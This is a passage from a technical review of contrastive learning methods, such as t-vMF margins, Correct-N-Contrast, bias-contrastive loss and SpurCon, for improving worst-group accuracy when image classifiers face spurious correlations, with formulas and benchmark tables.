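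The improvement in accuracy was modest, though. Worst-group accuracy was 78.6 per cent for group DRO with the correction for group size and 80.0 per cent for the combined method. The combined method also retrained its classifier on a small balanced validation set, which may account for some of the 1.4-point gain.

Park and colleagues report a similarly small improvement on CelebA with their two embedding penalties and a pretrained ResNet-50. Their method reached 91.4 per cent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 89.0 for group DRO. But the group DRO figure comes from an earlier benchmark. In a separate comparison, group DRO with early stopping reached 90.6 per cent, which reduces the gain from 2.4 points to 0.8.

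## What changes when the cosine is replaced or given a margin?

On CelebA hair colour, plain SupCon raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, but ordinary regularisers raised it more. Kutsuna then replaced the cosine with a related function and gave it different settings for positives and negatives. These settings introduce a *margin*, so a positive must be closer to the anchor than a negative by some angle to get the same score. Average worst-group accuracy over the same four training settings rose from 71.1 to 86.9 per cent at the best strength, slightly above the 85.0 of the best ordinary regulariser. Most of the gain seems to come from treating positives and negatives differently rather than from the new function.

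### The t-vMF similarity

Kobayashi (2021), in *t-vMF Similarity For Regularizing Intra-Class Feature Distribution*, introduced the function for ordinary classifiers. If $\psi$ is the angle between two vectors, their t-vMF similarity is

$$\phi_\kappa(\psi)=\frac{1+\cos\psi}{1+\kappa(1-\cos\psi)}-1,\qquad \kappa>-\tfrac12.$$

With $\kappa=0$, this is the cosine. For every $\kappa$, the similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In between, a positive $\kappa$ lowers the similarity and a negative $\kappa$ raises it. The name comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions, and Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

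Some trigonometry gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

$$\phi_\kappa(\psi)=\cos\psi',\qquad \tan\frac{\psi'}{2}=\sqrt{1+2\kappa}\,\tan\frac{\psi}{2}.$$

The t-vMF similarity is therefore the cosine of an adjusted angle. A positive $\kappa$ widens the original angle, and a negative $\kappa$ narrows it.

Kobayashi's classifier compares each embedding with one learned vector per class and uses the same $\kappa$ for all classes. With a large $\kappa$, an embedding must lie close to its class vector to score well, which makes the classes more compact. This helped on ImageNet-LT, where the largest class has 256 times as many images as the smallest. The error rate fell from 61.3 per cent with the cosine to 56.3 per cent at $\kappa=64$. On the classes with the fewest images, it fell from 84.3 to 77.7 per cent.

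On the full, balanced ImageNet, $\kappa$ values of 8 or more slightly increased the error, while $\kappa=-0.3$ reduced it from 23.1 to 22.6 per cent. Changing the similarity function alone can help when data are scarce, but these experiments concern rare classes, not rare groups within a class.

### How unequal parameters create a margin

Kutsuna uses the one-positive form of the contrastive loss, with a parameter $\kappa_p$ for positives and a smaller $\kappa_n$ for negatives. The loss for one anchor can be written as

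$$L_i=\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\Big(1+\sum_{n\in N(i)}\exp\frac{\phi_{\kappa_n}(\psi_n)-\phi_{\kappa_p}(\psi_p)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\psi_p$ and $\psi_n$ are the angles from the anchor to a positive and to a negative. With the cosine, the difference in the exponent is zero when the two angles are equal. With t-vMF similarities, the adjusted angles must be equal instead, which requires

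$$\tan\frac{\psi_p}{2}=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\kappa_n}{1+2\kappa_p}}\;\tan\frac{\psi_n}{2}.$$

The square root is less than 1 because $\kappa_p$ is larger than $\kappa_n$. A positive therefore has to lie at a smaller angle than a negative to get the same score, and the difference $\psi_n-\psi_p$ is the margin.

A single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 controls both parameters. Kutsuna sets $\kappa_n=-\alpha$ and chooses $\kappa_p$ so that a positive and a negative at 90 degrees have opposite scores:

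$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa_p}-1=-\Big(\frac{1}{1+\kappa_n}-1\Big).$$

Solving this gives $\kappa_p=\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$. The paper prints $\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$, which must be a slip. Its own example has $\alpha=0.4$ and $\kappa_p=2.0$, whereas the printed formula would give 0.22. With the corrected formula, the condition for equal scores simplifies to

$$\tan\frac{\psi_p}{2}=(1-2\alpha)\tan\frac{\psi_n}{2}.$$

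For $\alpha=0.1$, the parameters are $\kappa_n=-0.1$ and $\kappa_p=0.125$. At 90 degrees, a negative scores $1/0.9-1=0.11$ and a positive scores $1/1.125-1=-0.11$. To match the negative, a positive needs $\tan(\psi_p/2)=0.8$, which puts it at about 77 degrees and makes the margin 12.7 degrees. (If the code followed the printed formula, the margin would be 10.7 degrees.)

The margin depends on the negative's angle. At $\alpha=0.1$ it is 5.8 degrees for a negative at 30 degrees and 7.0 degrees for one at 150, and it vanishes at 0 and 180 degrees. ArcFace, a face recognition method, replaces $\cos\psi_p$ with $\cos(\psi_p+m)$, so a positive must be closer than the negative by the same angle $m$ whatever the negative's angle.

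In the earlier four-image example, the waterbird on land had a cosine of 0.2 with the anchor and the landbird on water had 0.6. With $\alpha=0.1$, their scores become 0.09 and 0.67, so the gap that training has to close grows from 0.40 to 0.58.

### Results on CelebA

The table compares the plain cosine with four strengths of Kutsuna's loss on hair colour. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on the whole test set, averaged over the four settings.

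| Similarity | Group DRO, fixed rate | CVaR-DRO, fixed rate | Group DRO, falling rate | CVaR-DRO, falling rate | Average | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 74.9 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 94.7 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.05$ | 83.4 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 93.3 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.1$ | 86.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.15$ | 84.7 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 90.7 |
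| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.2$ | 85.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 90.3 |

All four strengths beat the cosine in every setting, including the two with CVaR-DRO, where plain SupCon had not clearly improved results. The loss also stabilised training. With $\alpha=0.1$, worst-group accuracy no longer declined as training went on, whichever version of group DRO Kutsuna used.

The improvement comes with a drop in overall accuracy that plain SupCon mostly avoided. With ordinary group DRO and a falling learning rate, overall accuracy was 95.2 per cent for the cosine and 91.5 per cent at $\alpha=0.15$, a difference of roughly 740 errors on a test set of about 20,000 portraits. If blond men are the worst group in both cases, the 23-point gain there means about 40 more portraits classified correctly, and whether that justifies the additional errors depends on why the worst group matters.

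Stochastic depth offers a similar trade-off but gives up less overall accuracy. At its highest rate, it did about as well on the worst group as the new loss at $\alpha=0.1$ and was about one point more accurate overall. Even at its best, the new loss was below the 90.6 per cent that Jain and colleagues obtained from group DRO with early stopping.

### Results on other tasks

For recognising smiles, where no group is very small, the best $\alpha$ was 0.05, compared with 0.15 for hair colour. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 85.3 per cent with plain SupCon's cosine to 87.6 at $\alpha=0.05$, then fell steadily to 85.1 at $\alpha=0.2$. This strongest setting also lowered overall accuracy by almost two points. Because the best $\alpha$ differed between the two tasks, a new task would need its own search, using validation data with group labels.

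On Camelyon17, where Kutsuna used cross-entropy instead of group DRO, accuracies in per cent were as follows.

| Similarity | Training hospitals | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | 99.4 | 55.0 | 52.9 |
| Cosine | 98.3 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.05$ | 97.4 | 74.6 | 55.2 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.1$ | 97.2 | 80.2 | 63.4 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.15$ | 97.0 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
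| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.2$ | 97.2 | 79.7 | 53.7 |

At the first new hospital, the three larger values of $\alpha$ scored seven to eight points higher than the cosine, far more than the variation between runs could explain. But they only matched the strongest weight decay, which had reached 80.0 per cent. At the second new hospital, runs with the same settings had standard deviations of 7 to 12 points, so the apparent peak at $\alpha=0.1$ may be chance. On iWildCam, where plain SupCon had changed almost nothing, the new loss at $\alpha=0.1$ made no clear difference.

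### Is it the function or the margin?

Two of Kutsuna's experiments help separate the two explanations. The first used the same $\kappa$ for positives and negatives, which changes the similarity function without creating a margin. Worst-group accuracy stayed close to the cosine's. The second kept the cosine and added a fixed margin, as in ArcFace. The next table compares these runs with the t-vMF loss, for ordinary group DRO with a falling learning rate. It lists the fixed margins in degrees, converted from radians, and the t-vMF margins for a negative at 90 degrees.

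| Similarity | Margin in degrees | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 65.0 | 2.1 |
| Cosine, fixed margin | 5.7 | 81.0 | 1.1 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.05$ | 6.0 | 79.6 | 2.8 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.1$ | 12.7 | 83.8 | 4.7 |
| Cosine, fixed margin | 17.2 | 81.8 | 5.3 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.15$ | 20.0 | 88.4 | 1.0 |
| t-vMF, $\alpha=0.2$ | 28.1 | 85.8 | 1.5 |
| Cosine, fixed margin | 28.6 | 83.1 | 4.4 |

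A fixed margin of less than 6 degrees raised accuracy by 16 points. The best fixed margin gained 18 points over the cosine, compared with 23 for the best t-vMF loss. At similar margins, t-vMF scored 1.4 points lower than the fixed margin in one comparison and 6.7 and 2.7 points higher in the others. Only the 6.7-point difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and it uses the value of $\alpha$ with the highest test accuracy out of four. The shape of the function may therefore add a few points, but most of the gain does not depend on it.

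The reason the margin helps is less clear. Kutsuna argues that it acts as regularisation, but the loss doesn't behave differently at the point where two scores become equal. At Kutsuna's temperature and queue size, the coefficient on every positive is already almost at its maximum, so subtracting a constant from every positive's similarity would have almost no effect.

However, an angular margin also changes the slope of the similarity, which determines how strongly the loss pulls. For a positive 10 degrees from the anchor, the slope is only $\sin 10^\circ\approx0.17$ with the cosine, compared with 0.25 for t-vMF at $\alpha=0.15$, 0.27 with a fixed margin of 5.7 degrees and 0.62 with one of 28.6 degrees. The contrastive loss therefore pulls harder on positives that are already close when it uses t-vMF or a margin.

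The slopes may also explain why equal parameters had so little effect. After long training on two classes, most positives should lie near 0 degrees and most negatives near 180. A shared $\kappa$ then multiplies the pull on positives by $1+2\kappa$ and divides the push on negatives by the same number, so the two changes largely cancel. With Kutsuna's unequal parameters, the pull and the push both grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\alpha)$, or 1.43 at $\alpha=0.15$.

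The benefit of margins cannot come only from stronger forces, because raising the coefficient of plain SupCon to 10 strengthens both forces much more, but accuracy reached only 76.1 per cent. Margins may also help by changing which pairs receive the most force. Both kinds of margin strengthen the pull on nearby positives and weaken it on very distant ones. Lowering the temperature does the opposite, and it reduced accuracy. But if the anchor is a blond woman and the distant positives are blond men, a weaker pull on them is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss works by bringing the groups together. Measuring the distances between groups with and without a margin would help settle this.

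### Cosine against other measures

A study of image representations suggests that replacing the cosine altogether can be harmful. *CLEAR* (Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard, 2025) trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. One part of the vector was reserved for the label and the other for everything else, such as colour or drawing style. *CLEAR* applied a contrastive loss to the first part and the same loss, with positives and negatives swapped, to the second.

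Their score is the average information about the label per coordinate in the first part minus the average in the second, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. On CelebA, it was 0.40 with the cosine, 0.29 with Euclidean distance, and 0.10 and 0.09 with two measures that account for the vectors' uncertainty. The cosine also scored highest on the three other datasets in the comparison, though on a version of MNIST with altered drawing styles it led Euclidean distance by only 0.31 to 0.28.

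These results support the cosine as a starting point, but they provide little evidence about worst-group accuracy because the score does not measure whether a classifier succeeds on a rare group. Sun and colleagues also did not test a margin.

### A constant margin on biased data

Barbano and colleagues tested a margin in the similarity itself. They start from the condition that every positive should be more similar to the anchor than every negative by at least $\varepsilon$, or $s_n-s_p\le-\varepsilon$. For each positive, they minimise the larger of $-\varepsilon$ and the largest difference $s_n-s_p$, so that training gains nothing further once the condition holds. Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation gives

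$$\log\Big(e^{-\varepsilon}+\sum_{n\in N(i)}e^{s_n-s_p}\Big)=-\log\frac{e^{s_p}}{e^{s_p-\varepsilon}+\sum_{n\in N(i)}e^{s_n}}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the one-positive loss with $\varepsilon$ subtracted from the positive's similarity. Such a margin would have almost no effect in Kutsuna's set-up, but Barbano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and, on biased data, batches of 256 images. With ten equally common classes, an anchor in such a batch has about 230 negatives. If a positive has a cosine of 1 and the negatives have a cosine of 0, the coefficient on the positive is only about one per cent of its maximum, so a margin can still increase it.

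The gains on ordinary data were small. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding the margin to the loss of Khosla and colleagues raised accuracy from 82.0 per cent to between 82.5 and 82.8 per cent, depending on $\varepsilon$. The one-positive form with a margin reached 83.0 to 83.3 per cent.

Biased-MNIST is a harder test, in which the colour of the background matches the digit in up to 99.9 per cent of the training images. At that strength, accuracy on test images without the correlation was 11.8 per cent for cross-entropy and 33.2 per cent for the one-positive loss with a margin. Some or all of that gain may come from the contrastive loss rather than the margin. When Barbano and colleagues added their term that equalises the distances to positives with and without the anchor's background, accuracy rose to 90.5 per cent. With the extra term but no margin, it was still 89.6 per cent, a difference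 smaller than the variation between runs. (The coefficients of the two losses also differed slightly between these experiments.)

The pattern was similar on a set of face photographs in which most of the women are young and most of the men are older. Ordinary training reached 56.9 per cent, the loss with a margin 54.8, and the loss with both the margin and the extra term 64.8. A margin separates positives from negatives but does not constrain the order of the positives. Even when every waterbird is closer to the anchor than every landbird, the waterbirds that share the anchor's background can still be the closest.

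## Does it matter which same-label pairs are pulled together?

Choosing the pairs well can matter more than changing the similarity function. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues reached 62.3 per cent worst-group accuracy with plain SupCon. They raised this to 88.5 per cent by choosing positives with a different background from the anchor and negatives with the same background. Some of that gain probably comes from the more balanced batches this produces. With the true group labels, their method was only slightly better than group DRO.

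### How plain SupCon can keep the background

Under ordinary sampling on Waterbirds, a network that encodes only the background treats about 90 per cent of the positive and negative pairs correctly. The remaining pairs are too rare to outweigh them.

Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025), in *FairContrast*, derive a formula for the effect of the positives. They work with tables of personal data, where a sensitive attribute such as gender takes the place of the background. Let $Z$ be the embedding of an anchor, $Z^+$ that of a positive, $Y$ the label and $S$ the attribute. Contrastive training raises a lower bound on $I(Z;Z^+)$, the information that one embedding gives about the other. If a share $\pi$ of the positives are cross-group positives, then

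$$I(Z;Z^+)=I(Z;Y)+(1-\pi)\,I(Z;S\mid Y).$$

The last term is the information the embedding contains about the attribute beyond what the label provides. Its coefficient is positive, so same-group positives reward the network for encoding the attribute. The coefficient is about 0.9 for Waterbirds without balancing, and zero if all positives are cross-group.

Tayebi and colleagues conclude that training penalises this information, but that reverses the sign in their formula. The formula also assumes that the two embeddings of a cross-group pair are independent once the label is known, which is not strictly true with two backgrounds because one background then determines the other. The formula still explains why plain SupCon does not push the model to discard the background when most positives share it.

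Measurements on Waterbirds are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, after training with plain SupCon, the embeddings contained 0.48 nats of information about the background and 0.36 about the kind of bird. The maximum for two equally common backgrounds is $\log 2\approx0.69$.

### Correct-N-Contrast step by step

Correct-N-Contrast chooses more useful pairs without using group labels for the training data. The first of its two stages trains a model meant to rely on the spurious attribute.

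1. Train an ERM model with strong weight decay or for only a few epochs, so that it cannot memorise the exceptions. Among the candidates, Zhang and colleagues chose the model with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set.
2. Use this model's predictions as stand-ins for the spurious attribute. If the model classifies a waterbird as a landbird, the method assumes that the background is land.
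3. Choose an anchor that the ERM model classifies correctly, such as a waterbird on water. Its positives have the same label but a different prediction, so they should be waterbirds on land. Its negatives have a different label but the same prediction, so they should be landbirds on water.
4. Swap the roles. One of the waterbirds on land becomes the anchor, with waterbirds on water as its positives and landbirds on land as its negatives.
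5. Train a new network on the contrastive loss for both anchors and the cross-entropy loss for every image in the batch.

In the second step, Zhang and colleagues sorted the ERM model's embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes and matched each cluster to a class. This captured the background better than using the final layer's output directly. The resulting stand-ins were correct for 94.7 per cent of the backgrounds in Waterbirds and 84.0 per cent of the genders in CelebA.

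These pairs make the background useless for lowering the contrastive loss. For Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues used 17 positives, 17 negatives and a temperature of 0.1. Suppose that a network embeds only the background and gives land and water opposite vectors. If the stand-ins are correct, every positive has a cosine of −1 with the anchor and every negative a cosine of 1, so the loss is

$$\log\big(17+17e^{20}\big)\approx22.8,$$

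compared with a minimum of about $\log17\approx2.8$. A network that embeds only the kind of bird can reach the minimum.

### How much comes from the pairs

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the pairs. For each, the table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent and the estimated information about the spurious attribute. "Prediction" means the stand-in from the ERM model.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, information | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, information |
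|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | Different label | 62.3 | 0.484 | 61.5 | 0.322 |
| Same label, different prediction | Different label | 82.2 | 0.160 | 79.2 | 0.238 |
| Same label, different prediction | Same prediction | 86.1 | 0.016 | 75.0 | 0.213 |
| Same label, different prediction | Different label, same prediction | 88.5 | 0.002 | 88.8 | 0.145 |

The first row is plain SupCon and the last is Correct-N-Contrast. Changing only the positives raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. Choosing the negatives by both criteria added another 6 and 10 points. As worst-group accuracy improved, average accuracy fell from 96.8 to 90.9 per cent on Waterbirds but hardly changed on CelebA.

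However, the sampling also changes which images the classifier sees. Each Waterbirds batch contains 17 images from each of the four inferred groups, and the cross-entropy loss covers all 68. Correct-N-Contrast therefore reweights the groups, even though its objective has no group weights. Sampling by label alone would leave the 95/5 split within each class, so the plain SupCon version probably lacked this balance. Its worst-group accuracy was almost the same as ERM's 62.6 per cent.

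Batch construction had a large effect on Predictive Group Invariance, a different method tested in the same paper. This method trains a network to give similar predictions to same-label examples from different inferred groups. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 51.0 per cent with ordinary shuffled batches and 79.5 per cent with batches built like those of Correct-N-Contrast.

Comparing two papers gives a rough estimate of how much the contrastive loss adds to balancing. With true group labels, Sagawa and colleagues' tuned group-balanced sampling reached 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA, while Correct-N-Contrast reached 90.1 and 89.2 per cent. The differences are about two and six points, although the training details also differed.

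Group DRO leaves even less room for improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' own runs, it reached 89.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.9 on CelebA, and Correct-N-Contrast with true labels scored only 0.2 and 0.3 points higher. On Colored MNIST, the lead was 2.1 points, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 4.5. None of these differences clearly shows that the contrastive method is better.

The case for Correct-N-Contrast is stronger when the training data have no group labels. Without them, it still reached 88.5 and 88.8 per cent, close to group DRO with labels. In the same comparison, Just Train Twice reached 83.8 and 81.5 per cent, though Liu and colleagues had reported 86.7 for it on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Correct-N-Contrast had no advantage. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.9 per cent, compared with 69.3 for Just Train Twice, and its average accuracy was more than nine points lower.

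### Errors in the stand-ins

Zhang and colleagues also tested how errors in the stand-ins affect the second stage. On Colored MNIST, they started from the true colours and replaced each one at random with a given probability. With no errors, worst-group accuracy was 80.6 per cent for Correct-N-Contrast and 78.4 for Just Train Twice. Accuracy fell to 76.5 and 70.2 when the probability was 1 per cent, and to 53.2 and 43.6 when it was 25 per cent.

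Even 1 per cent is a severe test on this dataset, because only about 240 of the 48,000 training digits break the correlation. Changing some 400 colours at random creates more false exceptions than there are real ones. Correct-N-Contrast may tolerate this fairly well because a false exception still has the correct label. The pairs it forms are ordinary positives or negatives, which dilute the useful pairs but never pull different classes together.

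### Where to apply the contrastive loss

The benefit of good pairs also depends on which vectors the loss compares. Correct-N-Contrast normally has no projection head. When Zhang and colleagues added one that reduced the embedding from 2,048 to 128 dimensions, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.5 to 82.4 per cent. This fits the concern that a head can remove information about the background from its own output while the embedding keeps it. Kutsuna's experiments used such a head, which may be one reason plain SupCon helped less than ordinary regularisers in those experiments.

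Training with both losses at once also helped. When Zhang and colleagues first trained the embedding with the contrastive loss, then froze it and fitted the classifier, worst-group accuracy was 84.0 per cent. When they let the embedding change during the second step, ordinary training on the biased data largely undid the contrastive training. Leaving out the swap of roles gave 85.2 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the difference from the full method is uncertain.

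### Treating same-group examples as negatives

*Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning* (Hong and Yang, 2021) had already proposed a loss that uses only cross-group positives. This bias-contrastive loss keeps every other image in the denominator, so it pushes away images that share both the anchor's label and its spurious attribute, as it does negatives.

The earlier four-image example, at a temperature of 0.1, shows the difference. The table again gives derivatives multiplied by the temperature. A negative value means training pulls the image towards the anchor.

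| Compared image | Cosine | Plain SupCon | Bias-contrastive loss | Correct-N-Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.9 | +0.452 | +0.952 | not used |
| Waterbird on land | 0.2 | −0.499 | −0.999 | −0.982 |
| Landbird on water | 0.6 | +0.047 | +0.047 | +0.982 |
| Landbird on land | −0.1 | +0.000 | +0.000 | not used |

The bias-contrastive loss pulls the waterbird on land toward the anchor twice as strongly as plain SupCon does, but nearly all of its repulsion acts on the other waterbird. Correct-N-Contrast leaves that waterbird out and instead pushes away the landbird on water, which directly helps separate the classes.

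In the paper's appendix, Hong and Yang argue that the repulsion within a class is mostly temporary. At a very low temperature, the loss for a positive $j$ is approximately

$$\frac1\tau\max\Big(0,\ \max_a\,(s_{ia}-s_{ij})\Big),$$

which is zero once no other image is closer to the anchor than $j$. Waterbirds on water may then be as close to the anchor as waterbirds on land, but not closer. At their actual temperature of 0.07, some repulsion remains, so they add a cross-entropy loss to keep each class together. In most of their experiments, they multiplied the cross-entropy loss by only 0.01, which makes the contrastive loss the main objective rather than a light regulariser.

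An ordinary batch contains few cross-group positives, so Hong and Yang draw a separate batch for the contrastive loss. In that batch, an image with label $y$ and attribute $b$ appears with frequency proportional to $1/p(b\mid y)$, up to a cap. The cross-entropy batch stays unbalanced, so the group correction applies only to the contrastive loss.

They also tested a second correction, the bias-balanced loss, which applies to the classifier. During training, it adds $\log p(y\mid b)$ to each class's score, where $p(y\mid b)$ is the frequency of that class among training images with the same attribute. Because this term already supplies the frequency, the classifier is less likely to learn it from the image, and the term is removed at test time.

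On Biased-MNIST with a 99.9 per cent correlation, ordinary training reached 11.8 per cent accuracy, the bias-balanced loss 76.8, the bias-contrastive loss 94.5, and the two bias losses together 94.0. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on face photographs that go against the correlation. UTKFace is a collection of face photographs labelled by age, race and gender.

| Task | Spurious attribute | Cross-entropy | Bias-contrastive | Bias-balanced | Both |
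|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, CelebA | Gender | 59.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Heavy make-up, CelebA | Gender | 55.2 | 61.3 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Gender, UTKFace | Race | 79.1 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Gender, UTKFace | Age | 46.5 | 61.7 | 76.7 | 71.7 |

The bias-contrastive loss beat cross-entropy on every task. Adding it to the bias-balanced loss is closer to the question of whether a contrastive loss improves training that already corrects for groups. That addition raised accuracy by 6 points on make-up and lowered it by 5 on UTKFace with age, with little change on the other two tasks. Neither of the larger differences is more than about 1.5 times its standard error. Accuracy over all groups rose on all four tasks, but by at most 2.6 points. (Hong and Yang removed many images from both datasets to create the correlations they wanted, so the hair-colour results are not comparable with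 the usual CelebA figures.)

### Using a frozen pretrained model

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, adapted the same idea to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with that of a phrase such as "photo of a waterbird". Zhang and Ré froze CLIP and trained an adapter, a two-layer network that transforms CLIP's embeddings.

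CLIP's errors replace the ERM stage. Each anchor is an image that CLIP misclassifies, its positives are images of the same class that CLIP classifies correctly, and its negatives are the nearest images from other classes. A cross-entropy loss is added to the contrastive loss, with the misclassified images repeated until they are as common as the correctly classified ones.

Zhang and Ré tested the contrastive loss and the choice of hard pairs separately. The datasets Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02 have groups but no spurious attribute in the usual sense. In Living-17 the groups are subclasses, such as gibbons and gorillas within the class of apes, and in CIFAR-10.02 they are the sources of the images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

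| Contrastive loss | Hard examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| No | Yes | 56.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| Yes | No | 75.2 | 51.4 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |

The combination performed best on Waterbirds and CelebA but about eight points worse than an ordinary adapter on the other two datasets. Choosing pairs by a model's errors seems to help when those errors reflect a spurious attribute, and can hurt when they have other causes.

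On CelebA, most of the gain came from the sampling. A linear classifier with balanced sampling, based on groups inferred from CLIP's errors, reached 89.6 per cent, almost the same as the full method. But on Waterbirds, the better of two such classifiers reached only 63.9 per cent, so the adapter and its contrastive loss made a large difference.

### Weighting positives in SpurCon

SpurCon (Nadir and colleagues, August 2026) uses a weighted loss that gives more weight to positives that share the anchor's identity (its species or patient) but have a different spurious attribute. Two X-rays of one patient, with and without a chest tube, may otherwise look very similar, so they are a good pair for training the network not to rely on the tube.

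To find these pairs, SpurCon first estimates each image's spurious attribute, using 10 images from each group that an expert has annotated. It averages the embeddings of the annotated images for each value of the attribute, then gives every other image the value whose average has the highest cosine similarity to its embedding. SpurCon trains only a small projection head on top of a frozen image encoder and fits a logistic regression to the head's output.

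Nadir and colleagues tested the weights on artificial images with one or two holes, where a striped or dotted background was the spurious attribute and colour served as identity. They used the true backgrounds for this test. Plain SupCon reached 61.2 per cent worst-group accuracy, and the full weighting reached 80.7. Raising only the weight of pairs with the same identity and different backgrounds gave 78.5 per cent, so also raising the weight of pairs that share both may have added little. When the three sets of positives had equal total weights, accuracy was 60.3 per cent, no better than plain SupCon.

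There was no such comparison with plain SupCon on real images. The most useful baseline there is a linear classifier on the same frozen embeddings, with and without inverse-frequency group weights. In CheXpert, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays without relying on medical devices in the picture. In ISIC 2020, it is to recognise malignant skin lesions without relying on rulers in the picture. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were as follows.

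| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Reweighted linear classifier | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| Contrastive Adapters | 77.7 | 50.8 | 24.6 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

Reweighting alone produced 73 per cent of SpurCon's gain on Waterbirds, 95 per cent on CheXpert and 90 per cent on ISIC 2020. On the two medical datasets, Nadir and colleagues reweighted SpurCon's final classifier in the same way, so the additional 2.0 and 6.4 points are what the trained head and its balanced batches added to reweighting. Worst-group accuracy on ISIC is noisy because the test set has only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler and 88 without.

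On Waterbirds, SpurCon's final classifier had no group weights, yet it scored 7.7 points higher than the reweighted linear classifier. The contrastive stage had apparently already reduced the effect of the background. But SpurCon's head is a nonlinear network, and its additional layers may account for some of the gain. Nadir and colleagues did not test this by training a similar head with a reweighted classification loss.

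Contrastive Adapters did worse than the reweighted linear classifier on all three datasets, though on Waterbirds the two were about equally good, given a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The adapters' 77.7 per cent on Waterbirds was also below the 83.7 and 86.9 per cent that Zhang and Ré had reported for two versions of the model. All the methods used CLIP on Waterbirds, but the medical comparison is not entirely fair, because Nadir and colleagues ran the adapters on ordinary CLIP and ran SpurCon and the linear classifiers on BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images.

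SpurCon depends on reasonably accurate estimates of the spurious attribute. On ISIC 2020, corrupting 10 per cent of the estimated values lowered worst-group accuracy from 65.0 to 60.8 per cent. Corrupting 20 per cent lowered it to 54.7 per cent, below the accuracy of the reweighted linear classifier with uncorrupted estimates.

### Choosing negatives by demographic group

In face recognition, each class is one person, so a positive normally belongs to the same demographic group as the anchor, and only the negatives can vary in group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) added SupCon to ArcFace and compared three choices of negatives: all other people in the batch, only people from the anchor's ethnic group, and the 10 most similar people from that group.

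They aimed to make error rates more equal across groups. They measured the inequality of false matches, in which the system mistakes two people for one, on a scale from 0 (equal rates) to 1 (all errors in one group). With the smaller of two networks, the inequality on Racial Faces in the Wild, a test set with four ethnic groups, was 0.64 for ArcFace alone. It was 0.70 with all negatives, 0.82 with negatives from the same group and 0.58 with the 10 most similar negatives. The rate of correct matches rose by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

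Choosing the 10 most similar negatives lowered this inequality relative to the corresponding baseline in every reported test, including those with a larger network, unbalanced training data and other test sets. The other two choices gave mixed results. However, the values on Racial Faces in the Wild differ by multiples of about 0.06, as would be expected if each value were based on only about 11 false matches. The difference between 0.64 and 0.58 would then come from a single false match falling in a different group.

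The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Linghu and colleagues multiplied the cosines by 64, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.016. A negative whose cosine is 0.1 lower than another's then gets only $e^{-6.4}\approx0.002$ times the weight, so the loss already concentrates on the most similar faces. They did not report results using the 10 most similar negatives from all groups, a comparison that would show whether matching the ethnic group matters.

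### What the methods must know about groups

The methods differ considerably in the group information they require.

| Method | Training data | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-N-Contrast | No group labels | Group labels for the validation set, to choose both models |
| Contrastive Adapters | No group labels | Group labels for the validation set and a phrase for each class |
| SpurCon | 10 annotated images per group | Identities such as patient or species, if available |
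| Bias-contrastive loss | The spurious attribute of every image | None for the loss itself |
| Linghu and colleagues | The ethnic group of every person | None when the system is in use |

Hong and Yang also tested a version for data without attribute labels. It weights same-label pairs by how far apart they are in the embeddings of a second network, which they designed to detect only the spurious attribute. For coloured digits, they used a network that processes one pixel at a time and so can detect colour but not shape. With the 99.9 per cent correlation, accuracy was 65.0 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent when the loss used the true colours. Designing such a network still requires knowing what kind of attribute is spurious.

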